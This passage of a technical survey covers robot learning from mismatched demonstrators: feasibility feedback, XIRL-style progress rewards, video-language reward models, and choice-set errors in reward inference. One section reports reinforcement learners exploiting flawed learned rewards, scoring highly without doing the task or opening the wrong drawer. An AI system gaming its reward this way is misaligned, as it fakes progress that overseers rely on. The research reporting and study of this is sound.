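All of this happens after the demonstration is over. Takahashi and colleagues instead tell people which movements the robot can't follow, so that they can try again. Their system, FABCO, uses a handheld copy of the robot's gripper with two vibration motors in the handle.

The robot first follows random paths, from which FABCO learns the inverse and forward models that predict where the robot would end up after each demonstrated step. For each of the six numbers *d* that describe the gripper's position and orientation, the feasibility is

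f_d = exp( −|predicted_d − demonstrated_d| / σ )

The step's overall feasibility *f* is the average of the six values. During each demonstration, the handle vibrates with strength 1 − *f* when feasibility is low. Afterward, a screen shows the path colored by feasibility. Training excludes steps with *f* below 0.7 and any demonstration with ten such steps in a row.

Averaging can hide a serious problem. If a movement is far too fast in one direction but perfect in the other five numbers, *f* is at least 5/6, or about 0.83, and the step passes. By the published formula, the vibration starts only when *f* falls to 0.3, which is below the cutoff for keeping a step, so people could lose steps from the training data without feeling a warning.

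Fifteen participants demonstrated two tasks, first without feedback and then with one of three kinds, five people for each. In one task, they carried a peg around an obstacle from one vial to another without leaving the robot's workspace. In the other, they traced a circle for five laps, where the main difficulty was the robot's speed limit. Takahashi and colleagues trained a policy on each person's data and measured how often the robot succeeded:

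| Feedback | Peg | Circle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 26.7% |
| Screen | 78% | 60% |
| Vibration | 66% | 80% |
| Both | 90% | 88% |

The reported improvement of more than 3.2 times is the ratio of 88% to 26.7% in the circle task. The peg task has no such ratio because its baseline is zero.

Everyone worked without feedback first, so practice may explain some of the improvement, but it is unlikely to explain a rise from 0% to 90% because the demonstrations without feedback stayed poor. Dropping low-feasibility steps does not explain the rise either. When training used all the demonstrations recorded under both kinds of feedback, dropping these steps changed success only from 88% to 90% on the peg task and not at all on the circle. It helped much more when training used only the first half of the demonstrations, raising success from 32% to 76% and from 36% to 64%. People were still learning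 what the robot could do at that point, and there was less data to make up for their mistakes.

Vibration suited the circle task because people could slow down as soon as they went too fast, while the screen suited the peg task because they could study the path afterward and plan a better one. Vibration alone produced the most feasible peg demonstrations, but those demonstrations varied more between attempts, and policies trained on them did worse than those from the other two kinds of feedback. With five people per group, the smaller differences in the table are weak evidence.

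The workload questionnaires followed a similar pattern. On the peg task, people using only the screen rated their own performance significantly better than the others did. On the circle, vibration alone significantly increased effort and frustration, and adding the screen reduced both. The five people who had both kinds of feedback still tended to prefer the vibration. Neither kind shows people how to fix a movement, so novices may need many attempts. FABCO also does not yet check whether the robot can open and close its gripper as fast as the person did.

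Augmented reality can give people visual feedback as they move. Takahashi and colleagues describe an earlier system, ARCap, that displays the robot's workspace and speed limits, and they report that it also made the learned policies more successful.

### What people stop doing

Feedback works by making people move like the robot. This suits a team with one robot and little data, but it may remove skill that a better robot could have used. Suppose a person naturally traces a circle in 1.25 seconds but slows to 2.5 seconds because the handle vibrates. A faster robot that clones the recording will still take 2.5 seconds. An engineer could speed up the playback, but that would not restore a quick flick of the wrist, or a direct reach that the person replaced with a longer route to stay inside the workspace.

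FABCO's experiments did not measure this loss. Success in the circle task depended on staying close to the demonstrated path, so a slow demonstration counted as much as a fast one. The *LIMMT* results are a reason for caution, since removing the fastest movements hurt even the robot that could not fully perform them. But that robot learned by trial and error, and a cloned policy might gain less from movements its robot can't make.

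Filtering is easier to undo than live feedback. The original clips stay in the archive, so a team with a new robot or a better converter can run the filter again, but it cannot recover movements that live feedback led people to avoid. For a large library meant to serve many robots, it therefore seems better to let people move naturally and filter afterward.

A team that needs feedback could still record a few natural demonstrations before switching it on, as Takahashi and colleagues did for comparison. A method such as X-Diffusion might then use the coarse paths from those demonstrations. The team should also note which recordings had feedback, because slowing down to stop the handle from vibrating doesn't show that a person prefers to move slowly.

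## Rewards based on task progress instead of movement

A legged robot can follow another robot's ramp demonstration exactly, so the demonstration gets a perfect feasibility score, even though the stairs would take 3 steps instead of 7. Burnwal and colleagues describe another approach to mismatched dynamics, which matches how often the learner and demonstrator visit each state, but it would also keep the robot on the ramp. The learner could instead take only a measure of progress from the demonstration and find its own way to make that progress.

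Suppose progress runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the door, and the penalty at each step is the progress still missing. The ramp takes seven steps, with penalties of 6/7, 5/7 and so on down to 0, for a total reward of −3. The stairs take three steps, with penalties of 2/3, 1/3 and 0, for a total reward of −1. A learner that maximizes this reward and tries both routes will learn to take the stairs.

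The progress measure may be wrong on the stairs because nobody demonstrated them. Even if it shows no progress until the robot reaches the door, the stairs total −2, which is still higher than the ramp's total. The ramp's total is higher only if the measure shows the robot on the stairs as more than 1.5 times as far from the door as it was at the start.

If the reward were the progress gained at each step, the gains would add up to 1 on either route, so the learner would also need a discount or a time penalty to prefer the shorter one.

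### Aligning videos of different bodies

In *XIRL*, Zakka, Zeng and colleagues (2021) showed how to learn a measure of progress from videos of different bodies doing the same task. One of their examples is putting five pens into a cup. A human hand can scoop up all the pens at once, while a two-fingered gripper may have to move them one by one. The movements have little in common, but both videos show some of the same stages, such as an empty table and a full cup.

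XIRL, short for "cross-embodiment inverse reinforcement learning", needs no recorded actions and no labels for the stages. It trains an encoder, a neural network φ that turns each video frame into a list of 32 numbers called an embedding. Let uₜ be the embedding of frame *t* in one video, and let vₖ be the embedding of frame *k* in another. Training first finds the counterpart of uₜ in the second video, as a weighted average that favors similar frames:

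αₖ = exp(−‖uₜ − vₖ‖²) / Σₘ exp(−‖uₜ − vₘ‖²), ṽ = Σₖ αₖ vₖ

It then goes back from ṽ to the first video in the same way and computes the average frame number μ on which it lands:

βₖ = exp(−‖ṽ − uₖ‖²) / Σₘ exp(−‖ṽ − uₘ‖²), μ = Σₖ βₖ k

Temporal cycle-consistency uses the loss (μ − t)². A round trip that starts at frame 30 has a loss of 1 if it returns to frame 31 and 144 if it returns to frame 42.

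An encoder that recorded only which body was in the picture would have a high loss, because every frame of the second video would be equally distant from the starting frame and the round trip could not reliably return to it. To achieve a low loss, the encoder must record features that both videos share and that change as the task advances, such as the number of pens in the cup.

After training, the program averages the embeddings of all the videos' last frames to get a goal embedding *g*. The reward for a state *s* is

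r(s) = −‖φ(s) − g‖² / κ

where κ keeps the rewards in a convenient range. The learner then practices by reinforcement learning, with its own body and its own actions. The cycle-consistency loss does not require the distance to *g* to shrink steadily during the task, but Zakka and colleagues found that it tracked progress well in practice.

Some earlier methods compared the learner's state with the demonstrator's state at the same moment, which assumes both work at the same speed. XIRL's reward does not depend on elapsed time, so a learner that reaches the goal sooner is penalized for less time.

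### Three blocks and four bodies

To test XIRL, Zakka and colleagues built X-MAGICAL, a simulated two-dimensional world in which an agent has to push three blocks into a zone at the top. The agent is a short, medium or long stick, or a round gripper with two arms. Zakka and Zeng (2022) explain in *Robot See, Robot Do* that the long stick can clear all three blocks in one sweep, while the short stick has to go back and forth. On average, the medium stick's demonstrations lasted 1.2 times as long as the long stick's, the short stick's lasted 1.7 times as long, and the gripper's lasted 2.3 times as long.

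The main experiment left out one body at a time. The encoder trained on about 1,000 successful demonstrations from each of the other three bodies, and the remaining body then learned the task from the resulting reward. XIRL did better than three other learned rewards for all four bodies. Agents using XIRL's reward also needed no more practice than agents using the simulator's true reward, the fraction of blocks in the zone, and sometimes needed less. XIRL's reward gives the agent some guidance as it moves a block toward the zone, while the true reward doesn't change until the block arrives.

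The long stick is the most relevant case because all three of its demonstrators used slower methods. It had 50 time steps to finish, while the other bodies had 100. A long stick that copied the short stick's trips would probably have run out of time, so its success is good evidence that the reward allowed it to use its own method. But the experiment measured success rather than speed, so it doesn't show how close the long stick came to the fastest time possible for its body.

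*Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) reports a clearer number for RAPL, a related method. Its version of the task favors pushing the blocks together as a group, which is hard for the short stick because the blocks slip away. The short stick succeeded about 60% of the time. When the medium stick learned from a reward whose encoder was trained only on short-stick videos, it succeeded about 80% of the time, roughly as well as with the true reward. RAPL learns its embedding from preference rankings and rewards resemblance to a preferred video rather than closeness to a goal. The result therefore supports learned video rewards in general more than it supports XIRL's formula.

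Evidence from human videos is thinner. XIRL learned a reward from videos of people pushing a puck and used it to train a robot arm in simulation. Zakka and Zeng report that the arm reached 80% of full performance about 85% faster than with an earlier method that needed hand-matched frames. Zakka and colleagues also filmed people moving pens with bare hands, tongs, tweezers and other tools, but no robot learned from these videos. Average times ranged from 11 to 38 seconds. In one example, leaving the pens in the first cup earned about half the reward of finishing the task.

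### Keeping the body and the background out

An embedding can still encode the demonstrator's body or surroundings along with task progress. In *Reinforcement Learning from Passive Data via Latent Intentions* (2023), several methods learned useful features on X-MAGICAL from videos of the learner's own body, but only one still worked with videos of other bodies.

*Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos* (Kumar, Zamora and colleagues, 2022) introduces GraphIRL, which detects the objects in each frame and keeps only the corners of a box around each object and the distances between objects. A network computes an embedding from these numbers, and the rest of the method follows XIRL. Color and texture can't affect the reward because the network never receives them.

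They tested this by changing the appearance of X-MAGICAL between learning the reward and learning the task. With a new body and a new appearance together, GraphIRL succeeded 99% of the time for the long stick and 58% for the gripper, compared with 56% and 35% for XIRL. They also learned rewards from human videos, trained policies in simulation and ran them 15 times per task on a real arm:

| Task | XIRL | GraphIRL | Hand-designed reward |
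|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 4 | 13 | 14 |
| Pushing a block | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Putting a peg in a box | 1 | 8 | 9 |

Kumar and colleagues emphasize that GraphIRL beat the hand-designed reward at pushing. Its lead of two successes in 15 trials could easily be chance, but it also won in simulation, by 83% to 51%. The evidence that it beats XIRL is much stronger. But GraphIRL relies on boxes around objects, which can't show whether a cloth is folded or a cup is full.

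### Adding failures to the videos

XIRL assumes that every video ends in success. In *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024) tested what happens when some do not. They used 200 demonstrations each from the short stick, long stick and gripper, split evenly by how many of the three blocks reached the zone, and then trained the medium stick.

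XIRL failed, and the medium stick could not get even one block close to the zone. The likely cause is its alignment method, temporal cycle-consistency, which tends to match the end of a failed video with the end of a successful one. The learned reward did rise toward the end of a failed attempt. The goal embedding was not at fault, because the researchers had supplied real examples of the finished task.

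Two remedies recovered much of the lost performance. One sorted the videos into 18 groups by quality and aligned them only within each group. The other dropped the alignment and learned a reward from 5,000 judgments about which of two videos was better. Neither performed as well as XIRL trained only on successes. A program with access to the true reward supplied all the ratings and judgments, so the results might be worse with people, who make mistakes.

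The most accurate reward did not produce the best policy. Mattson and colleagues checked how often each learned reward ranked two new videos correctly:

| Method | Correct rankings | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|
| XIRL, successes only | 84% | Best |
| Pairwise judgments | 85% | Good |
| XIRL within quality groups | 71% | Good |
| XIRL, mixed quality | 75% | Failed |

The reward from pairwise judgments rose when blocks entered the zone but gave little guidance between those moments. The medium-stick agent learned to push in as many blocks as it could at once and had little incentive to go back for the third block. XIRL trained on successful demonstrations kept rewarding the agent even while it moved away from the zone to collect more blocks. How well a reward ranks finished videos is apparently a poor indicator of whether it will guide a learner through the middle of the task.

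### Progress scores from video-language models

XIRL needs a new set of videos for each task. Much of the work since 2025 instead uses video-language models, which can score progress on many tasks from a video and a written instruction. Describing the goal in words also makes the reward depend less on how any one demonstrator did the task.

*TOPReward* (2026) uses an existing model without further training. The reward is the probability the model assigns to the task being complete. Other systems train a model specifically for scoring. *RoboReward* (2026), for example, rates a whole attempt from 1 to 5. In *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026), a robot learned a simulated microwave-opening task better from this rating than from a plain success signal, but worse than from rewards given at every step.

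In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested how well robots can learn from a progress score alone. They trained a model on 1.2 million written explanations of progress, drawn from 41,000 videos. Robots then started from random behavior and learned with this model's scores as their only reward, without demonstrations or a success signal. The robots learned 24 of 40 unseen tasks, compared with fewer than 10 under any competing reward model. The competitors included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, general-purpose models from 2025 that newer ones have since overtaken.

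Progress scores can also select data for behavior cloning. *Large Reward Models* (2026) collected 60 real-robot attempts per task, repeated the best ones more often in training and discarded the worst. It cut off partly successful attempts shortly after their point of greatest progress, so the robot could learn from the good beginning without the failure that followed.

### When elapsed time stands in for progress

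Training these models requires progress labels, which are easiest to get from elapsed time. For example, frame 40 of a successful 100-frame video is labeled roughly 40% complete. In their survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) identify this as a weakness because real progress is uneven. Schroeder and colleagues also labeled their real-world videos by elapsed time, but they added reversed segments as examples of lost progress.

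Suppose a person takes 3 seconds to pick up a jug, waits 5 seconds for a kettle to boil and pours for 2 seconds. The frames of the wait look almost identical, but their progress labels run from 30% to 80%. A model trained on them will probably predict about 55% throughout the wait, so a robot would earn a large reward for reaching a pause that accomplished nothing. Dividing elapsed time by the video's length corrects for the demonstrator's overall speed, but not for hesitations or the extra time the demonstrator's body needed for one part of the task.

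Differences in pace also make videos harder to align. *BATCH* (2026) matches human and robot videos using a later version of temporal cycle-consistency, then stretches and compresses their timelines to improve the match. Without the second step, the measured overlap for putting an object in a container fell from 57.8% to 24.7% in unfamiliar scenes. The effect was smaller in the other tests.

Repetition causes a different problem. *TimeRewarder* (2025), which learns rewards from the time between video frames, has trouble with tasks with frequent back-and-forth movement. Zhang and colleagues point out that picking up the first of several objects can look nearly the same as picking up the second, so a model without memory may give both the same score. The short stick's repeated trips are easier to score because the picture shows how many blocks are already in the zone.

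*Event2Reward* (2026) tries to correct for uneven pace. It gives the model a short history of the task and trains it to detect whether progress has increased, stalled or reversed.

### When the learner finds the errors

A learner practicing by trial and error will visit states that no demonstrator reached. It must do this to find a better method, but the reward model was not trained on those states. For example, a long stick may gather all three blocks before any of them reaches the zone, which a short stick rarely does. If the encoder's output wrongly indicates poor progress for this arrangement, the learner may give up a good method. If it wrongly indicates good progress for a useless arrangement, the learner may seek that arrangement out.

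Video-language models make both kinds of error. *RoboReward* reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 2 out of 5 to a robot that had opened a drawer as instructed, and 5 out of 5 to one that was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it in the air above. Schroeder and colleagues found that robots quickly learned to exploit such errors, earning high scores from GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro without doing the task.

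These failures are easy to notice if someone checks the success rate. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found one that is harder to notice because success rises too. A simulated robot had to open the middle of several drawers. It started with a success rate of 17.2% and opened the wrong drawer, failing the task, in 14.1% of attempts. Training with different rewards changed these rates as follows:

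| Reward | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer, a learned progress and success model | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| True task completion | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

The same thing happened on a real arm, with 120 trials per condition. The wrong-drawer rate was 8.3% before training, 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training with the true reward.

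Robometer scored successes above failures involving the wrong drawer only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. On the usual test, it scored a random success above a random failure about 85% of the time, but most of those failures were attempts in which little happened, which are easy to recognize.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that penalizes large departures from the initial policy. The best policy multiplies the initial probability of each outcome by exp(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that successes and wrong drawers both score 0.6, other failures score 0.1, and β is 0.5. The probabilities of the three outcomes then change from 17%, 14% and 69% to about 30%, 25% and 45%. Wrong drawers become more common because they score higher than other failures, even though they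 don't score higher than successes.

Luo and colleagues also used this explanation to predict correctly which of three arrangements in a block-stacking task would lead the robot to stack the wrong block more often after training. Training raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not increase them in the other two. They then fixed the drawer reward by redrawing each video with the objects not named in the instruction in their original places. Opening the wrong drawer no longer looked like progress, and training raised success by 14.1 points and wrong drawers by only 1.9.

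Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ARS*, found that several other reward models also gave credit for moving the wrong object, even in simple scenes. Luo and colleagues cite earlier evidence that more capable agents exploit flawed rewards more effectively. A learner that can do more than its demonstrators can find better methods, but it can also reach more states where the reward is wrong.

### What a progress reward ignores

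Even an accurate measure of progress may omit something the demonstrator cared about. In another task from *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, the user wanted the agent to keep the blocks out of a forbidden area. A reward built like XIRL's gave high scores to videos in which the agent pushed the blocks straight through that area, because the blocks were getting closer to the goal.

A demonstrator's choice of the ramp is ambiguous in the same way. The demonstrator might have wheels, or somebody might have just painted the stairs. With a progress reward, a legged learner takes the stairs in both cases. To avoid the wet paint, it would need to know whether the demonstrator could have climbed the stairs.

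## What the demonstrator could have done instead

A demonstrator's behavior reveals a preference only among the options they had, so taking the ramp is evidence of disliking stairs only if they could have climbed them. Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2019) describe the two extremes for human choices in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*. Choosing an option shows that a person prefers it to all the others if they could have picked any of them, but it reveals nothing about their preferences if it was their only option.

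### One trip up the ramp

Many inverse reinforcement learning methods assume that the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, so it usually picks better options but sometimes doesn't. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use this model for many kinds of human feedback. For a demonstrator with reward *r* and choice set C, the probability of showing trajectory ξ is

P(ξ | r, C) = exp(β r(ξ)) / Σ exp(β r(ξ′)), summing over every ξ′ in C

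At β = 0 the demonstrator chooses at random, and at very high β it always picks the best option. If a reward function gives a high value to an option the demonstrator passed up, that option makes the sum large and the demonstrator's actual choice less probable, so the choice is evidence against that reward function.

Suppose a wheeled robot takes the seven-step ramp instead of the three-step stairs. Before seeing this choice, an observer who assumes β = 1 considers it equally likely that the robot is indifferent to stairs or that it dislikes them, with an extra penalty of 8 for using them.

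| Explanation | Return for ramp | Return for stairs | Chance of taking the ramp if both routes are possible | Chance if only the ramp is possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to stairs | −7 | −3 | 1.8% | 100% |
| Stairs cost 8 extra | −7 | −11 | 98.2% | 100% |

If the observer wrongly thinks the robot could have climbed the stairs, the estimated probability that the robot dislikes stairs rises from 50% to 98.2% after one demonstration. The probability stays at 50% if the observer knows the robot has wheels and cannot climb stairs, because the robot is equally likely to take the ramp whether or not it dislikes stairs.

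More data makes the mistake worse. A second trip up the ramp raises the observer's confidence in the wrong belief to 99.97%, as would a single trip if the observer assumed β = 2. The informed observer stays at 50% however many trips it sees.

The opposite mistake is milder. If a legged robot takes the ramp because it dislikes stairs, an observer who wrongly thinks it has wheels also stays at 50%. The observer fails to learn that the robot dislikes stairs, but doesn't come to believe anything false about its preferences.

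Jeon and colleagues distinguish explicit choice sets from implicit ones. When someone picks the better of two videos, the set is explicit because the robot is given both options. The set is implicit in a demonstration, so learning from one requires an assumption about what else the person could have done, usually that they could have shown any trajectory. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption can lead to worse inferences about the reward.

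Economists have made the same kind of mistake. Some studies of risky choices found implausibly strong risk aversion. Barseghyan and colleagues later studied households' choices of car insurance deductibles. Low risk aversion could explain these choices, but only if more than three in four households had chosen from a limited set of deductibles.

Their method assumes only that each household considered some minimum number of options. If a household considered at least *k* of *n* options, its choice must be among its *n* − *k* + 1 favorites. For example, a household that considered at least two of three deductibles can't have picked its least favorite. If *k* is 1, the choice doesn't rule out any preferences.

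Adding options that people never considered is a particular problem because it makes the usual estimates inconsistent, meaning that even unlimited data would not make them correct (Crawford, Griffith and Iaria, 2020, *A Survey of Preference Estimation with Unobserved Choice Set Heterogeneity*). Crawford and colleagues estimated how strongly price affects which chocolate bars people buy. In the figures they later published in *Correction for Craword, Griffith and Iaria (2021)* (2022), the average price coefficient was −1.74 assuming shoppers considered every product, but −0.78 assuming they considered only products they had bought before.

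### Five ways to get the choice set wrong

Freedman, Shah and Dragan's *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper, larger pack. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

Freedman and colleagues sort such errors into five classes, each labeled with a letter and a number. The letter shows whether the person could have chosen the best option, which is the one with the highest true reward for them across their real choice set and the set the robot assumes. The number shows how the two sets differ.

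| Class | Did the person have the best option? | The robot's assumed set | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Leaves out real options | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | Adds options the person lacked | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | Adds options the person lacked | 0.23 |
| B3 | No | Does both | 2.06 |

There is no B1, because a robot that only leaves options out cannot include a best option that the person lacked.

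Freedman and colleagues measured regret in simulations on four 20-by-20 grids containing lava and a goal. The true reward had weights for touching lava, reaching the goal and each time step. A simulated person picked the best route in their choice set, and the robot used the Boltzmann formula to infer the weights on lava and time. They tested 24 pairs of choice sets per class. Regret is relative to a robot that knew the person's real choice set, so it is negative when the wrong set happened to produce better behavior.

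The median regret was 0 in every class, so most errors did not change the robot's behavior enough to matter. The mean regrets of A1 and A2 are exact opposites. Suppose a person would choose the same route from set X as from set Y. If the robot loses 2 points by assuming X when the truth is Y, it gains 2 points by assuming Y when the truth is X, because the two cases compare the same two inferences in opposite order. The average regret is zero if both cases are equally likely. A wrong choice set can help by making the robot more confident in the true reward than the evidence justifies.

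This proof doesn't help much with demonstrators who have limits, because it requires the person to make the same choice from either set. That requirement fails when one set contains a better option that the person doesn't have.

The worst errors came from B3. In one example, a person has only two routes, both long and full of lava, and picks the one with slightly less lava. The robot's assumed set omits the rejected route and adds shorter ones with less lava. The chosen route is then the longest in the set and has the most lava, so the robot wrongly infers that the person prefers long routes with lots of lava, when the opposite is true. The largest regret in B3 was 24.7, and a few errors like this account for much of the high mean.

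In B2, the robot's set includes everything the person could have done, so it usually contains something worse than what they chose. This gives the robot some evidence in the right direction. The ramp is an exception because the wheeled robot had only one option. An observer who adds the stairs to the set has nothing worse to compare the ramp with, and again concludes the opposite of the truth.

A realistic bias can have similar effects. In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as people tend to do when something is called a goal. The best of these routes crossed lava. The robot assumed that the person had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. That one extra option led to a regret of 0.67.

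A robot can tell that its assumed set is wrong if the person does something outside it. Other errors are harder to detect. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) has the robot estimate β along with the reward. If β is low for every reward the robot considers, none of them explains the person's behavior well. This check is meant for a robot that doesn't know about one of the person's goals, such as keeping cups close to the table. It would probably miss the errors with the ramp and the lava, because in both cases a wrong reward explains the behavior very well.

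### Assuming the teacher could do little else

Jonnavittula and Losey expect robots to get the choice set wrong, so they ask which kind of error is safer. In their main example, someone uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee upright. The controls are so awkward that even the person's best attempt tilts the cup and spills most of the coffee.

Suppose the robot considers two possible rewards, the fraction of coffee kept and the fraction spilled, and assumes β = 5. The user spills 75%. If the robot assumes the user could instead have spilled 0%, 25%, 50% or 100%, it becomes 92% sure that the user wanted to spill. If it assumes the only alternative was to spill everything, it becomes 78% sure that the user wanted to keep the coffee in the cup.

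Jonnavittula and Losey prove several propositions about these errors, assuming that the user always picks the best available option and that no two trajectories have equal reward. The learner then keeps every candidate reward under which the demonstration is the best option in the assumed set and rules out the rest. Adding options to that set can therefore rule out more rewards but can't restore any, and removing options can only restore some.

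A robot that overestimates the user's ability therefore tends to be overconfident, and one that underestimates it tends to be too cautious. This also depends on the robot's prior being fairly even. If one reward started with most of the probability, restoring it after it had been ruled out could make the robot more certain.

Overestimating the user's options has a worse worst case than underestimating them. A robot that overestimates may assume the user had an option that is better, by the user's true reward, than anything the user could actually do. Because the user didn't choose that option, the robot eliminates the true reward and can become certain of a wrong one. A robot that underestimates never eliminates the true reward, because the user's best option is still the best in any smaller set that contains it. At worst, it assumes the user had no alternative and learns nothing.

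The robot could instead wait for the user to demonstrate the whole choice set, but people trying to teach well rarely show their worst options. For example, if a user can only tilt the cup or flip it over completely, and β = 5, the robot has at most a 29% chance of seeing the cup flipped at least once in 50 demonstrations.

The robot therefore generates its own alternatives from each demonstration ξ, in three ways:

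- **Noisier.** It deforms the path at random, ξ′ = ξ + Aσ, where σ is the noise and A sets the shape of the deformation.
- **Sparser.** It looks for joystick inputs U that follow a similar path with less input, by minimizing ‖ξ − g(U)‖² + λ‖U‖₁². Here *g* converts inputs into a trajectory, and λ sets how much sparseness matters.
- **Steadier.** It looks for inputs that change less from moment to moment, by minimizing ‖ξ − g(U)‖² + λ Σ‖uₜ − uₜ₋₁‖².

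The assumed choice set contains only the demonstrations and these alternatives, all of which should be easy for the user. But a user with a tremor may be unable to keep the joystick steady enough to follow the steadier path. If that path also spilled less coffee, the learner would treat the user's not taking it as evidence that the user wanted to spill.

In simulations, Jonnavittula and Losey gave each demonstrator a different limit. One could see only part of a field of lava, two could change their inputs only at a limited rate while balancing a pole or landing a spacecraft, and one had to steer three cars but could control only one at a time. The robot that used generated alternatives inferred the true reward from these flawed demonstrations at various values of β. A robot that assumed every trajectory was possible was overconfident.

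They then had ten students teach a real seven-joint arm with a two-axis joystick. The students had to drop trash into a bin behind an obstacle without being able to rotate the gripper, stack a marker while the arm moved erratically, and carry coffee while sideways motion tilted the cup. Each student gave three to five demonstrations per task. The robot that assumed the students had unlimited ability reproduced the flawed demonstrations. A robot that used only noisy alternatives, a variant of D-REX, did not fully recover what the students meant. The robot that also used sparser and steadier alternatives had the lowest reward error and regret, and the students rated it significantly higher.

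This is good evidence that the method can undo a limit. But the researchers built a limit into every task, so the study doesn't show how often the method would wrongly correct the behavior of people who could do exactly what they wanted.

### Which way to err

The two papers seem to conflict. The robot in Freedman and colleagues' gridworlds was overconfident in class A1, where its choice set was too small, but Jonnavittula and Losey prove that a robot with too small a choice set should be cautious.

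The simulated people in the gridworlds always picked their best option, but the robot's formula allowed for mistakes. A robot that expects mistakes takes account of options almost as good as the one the person chose.

Suppose a legged robot climbs a three-step staircase when it could have taken the seven-step ramp or any of ten other staircases with four steps each. With β = 1 and the same two explanations as before, the correct probability that the robot is indifferent to stairs is 92.7%. An observer who overlooks the ten other staircases gets 98.2%, which is overconfident. An imperfect chooser who didn't mind stairs would often have picked one of those ten, so the robot's choice of this staircase is weaker evidence of indifference than it seems. An observer who expects perfect choices gets 100% with or without the ten other staircases, as the proposition allows.

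Different assumptions about rationality therefore explain how both results can be true, but they probably don't explain why the gridworld results leaned toward overconfidence. Leaving options out can also make an observer too cautious at β = 1, as when the observer of a legged robot on the ramp overlooks the stairs. In Jonnavittula and Losey's simulations, robots with small sets were still cautious even though the simulations allowed for mistakes. The particular options in each set must matter too. Repeating the gridworld tests at several values of β would show how much of the difference comes from the assumptions about rationality.

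The papers also give opposite advice. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set, partly because this makes B3 less likely. But a set that omits some of the person's options and adds none also avoids B3. If the person picks their best option, such a set always falls into A1, where the mean regret was 0.04. A set that is too large falls into A2 (mean regret −0.04) if the person had the best option and B2 (mean regret 0.23) if they didn't.

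For a demonstrator with serious limits, Freedman and colleagues' results slightly favor the smaller set of options, although 24 tests per class are too few to reliably distinguish 0.04 from 0.23. The most dangerous set leaves out some of the person's real options and includes others they lacked. A robot can also treat the limit as unknown and infer it along with the goal, instead of committing to one set.

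### Fitting the action the person may have meant

Behavior cloning has no reward or choice set, but it has a related problem, because it treats every recorded action as the right one. Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, introduce Counter-BC, which also considers actions that the person may have meant but didn't show. They assume that each recorded action *a* is an intended action plus an error, and that the intended one is probably nearby:

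C(s, a) = all actions a′ with ‖a′ − a‖ ≤ Δ

This is a set of possible intentions rather than a choice set, since it contains what the person may have been trying to do. Counter-BC then minimizes

L = Σ over recorded (s, a) Σ over a′ in C(s, a) of −π̂(a′ | s) log π(a′ | s)

Here π is the policy, and π̂ is π restricted to C(s, a) and rescaled to sum to 1. For each recorded state, the loss is the entropy of π̂ minus the logarithm of the total probability π gives to C(s, a). The loss is therefore lowest when π puts all its probability on any one action within Δ of the recorded one.

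The loss doesn't favor the recorded action over any other action in the set. Neural networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs, and this tendency determines which action the policy learns. Suppose a person playing air hockey responds to three nearly identical shots by moving the paddle at speeds of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. With Δ = 0.2, the policy can use 0.4 every time without penalty, while ordinary behavior cloning would still reward fitting the differences. At Δ = 0, Counter-BC is the same as ordinary behavior cloning. If Δ is large enough to cover every action, any confident policy gets the lowest possible loss, including one that ignores the demonstrations.

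Sagheb and Losey tested the method with 20 students, simulated demonstrators and existing recordings from six operators of differing skill. The table shows Counter-BC's average improvement in score or success rate over ordinary cloning and over the strongest of the other three cloning methods.

| Task | Over ordinary cloning | Over the strongest alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing an intersection | 10% | 8% |
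| Balancing a pole | 39% | 38% |
| Racing a car from images | 2,370% | 276% |
| Putting a can in a bin | 21% | 11% |

The gain in the racing task was huge partly because the other methods drove only a short distance. When the simulated demonstrators acted perfectly most of the time and randomly otherwise, a method that imitates the most common action sometimes did better than Counter-BC, because the most common action was the right one.

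The same 20 students also used a joystick to teach a real arm to play air hockey, recording two minutes each. Sagheb and Losey pooled the recordings and trained each method 50 times on samples of 10 to 160 seconds of play. Counter-BC hit the puck more often than all three alternatives (p < 0.001) and took less time per hit. It moved no more efficiently than one alternative, which stayed near its starting position and often missed. The p-values come from retraining on the same pooled recordings, so they show that the result is reliable for these students but are weaker evidence that it would hold for other people.

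The designer has to choose Δ. When it was too large, performance fell, sometimes below that of ordinary cloning. For actions scaled to a maximum size of 1, Sagheb and Losey recommend a Δ of about 0.2 for skilled teachers and 0.5 for novices. Counter-BC also tends to merge behaviors that the teacher varied on purpose, such as passing an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right.

Counter-BC corrects errors that vary from one moment to the next, so we shouldn't expect it to remove a consistent limit. If the joystick tilts the coffee cup by the same amount on every trip, the simplest policy that fits the recordings also tilts the cup. Jonnavittula and Losey's method can go beyond everything the user showed, but it requires a stronger assumption about what the user intended.

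### When a habit looks like a goal

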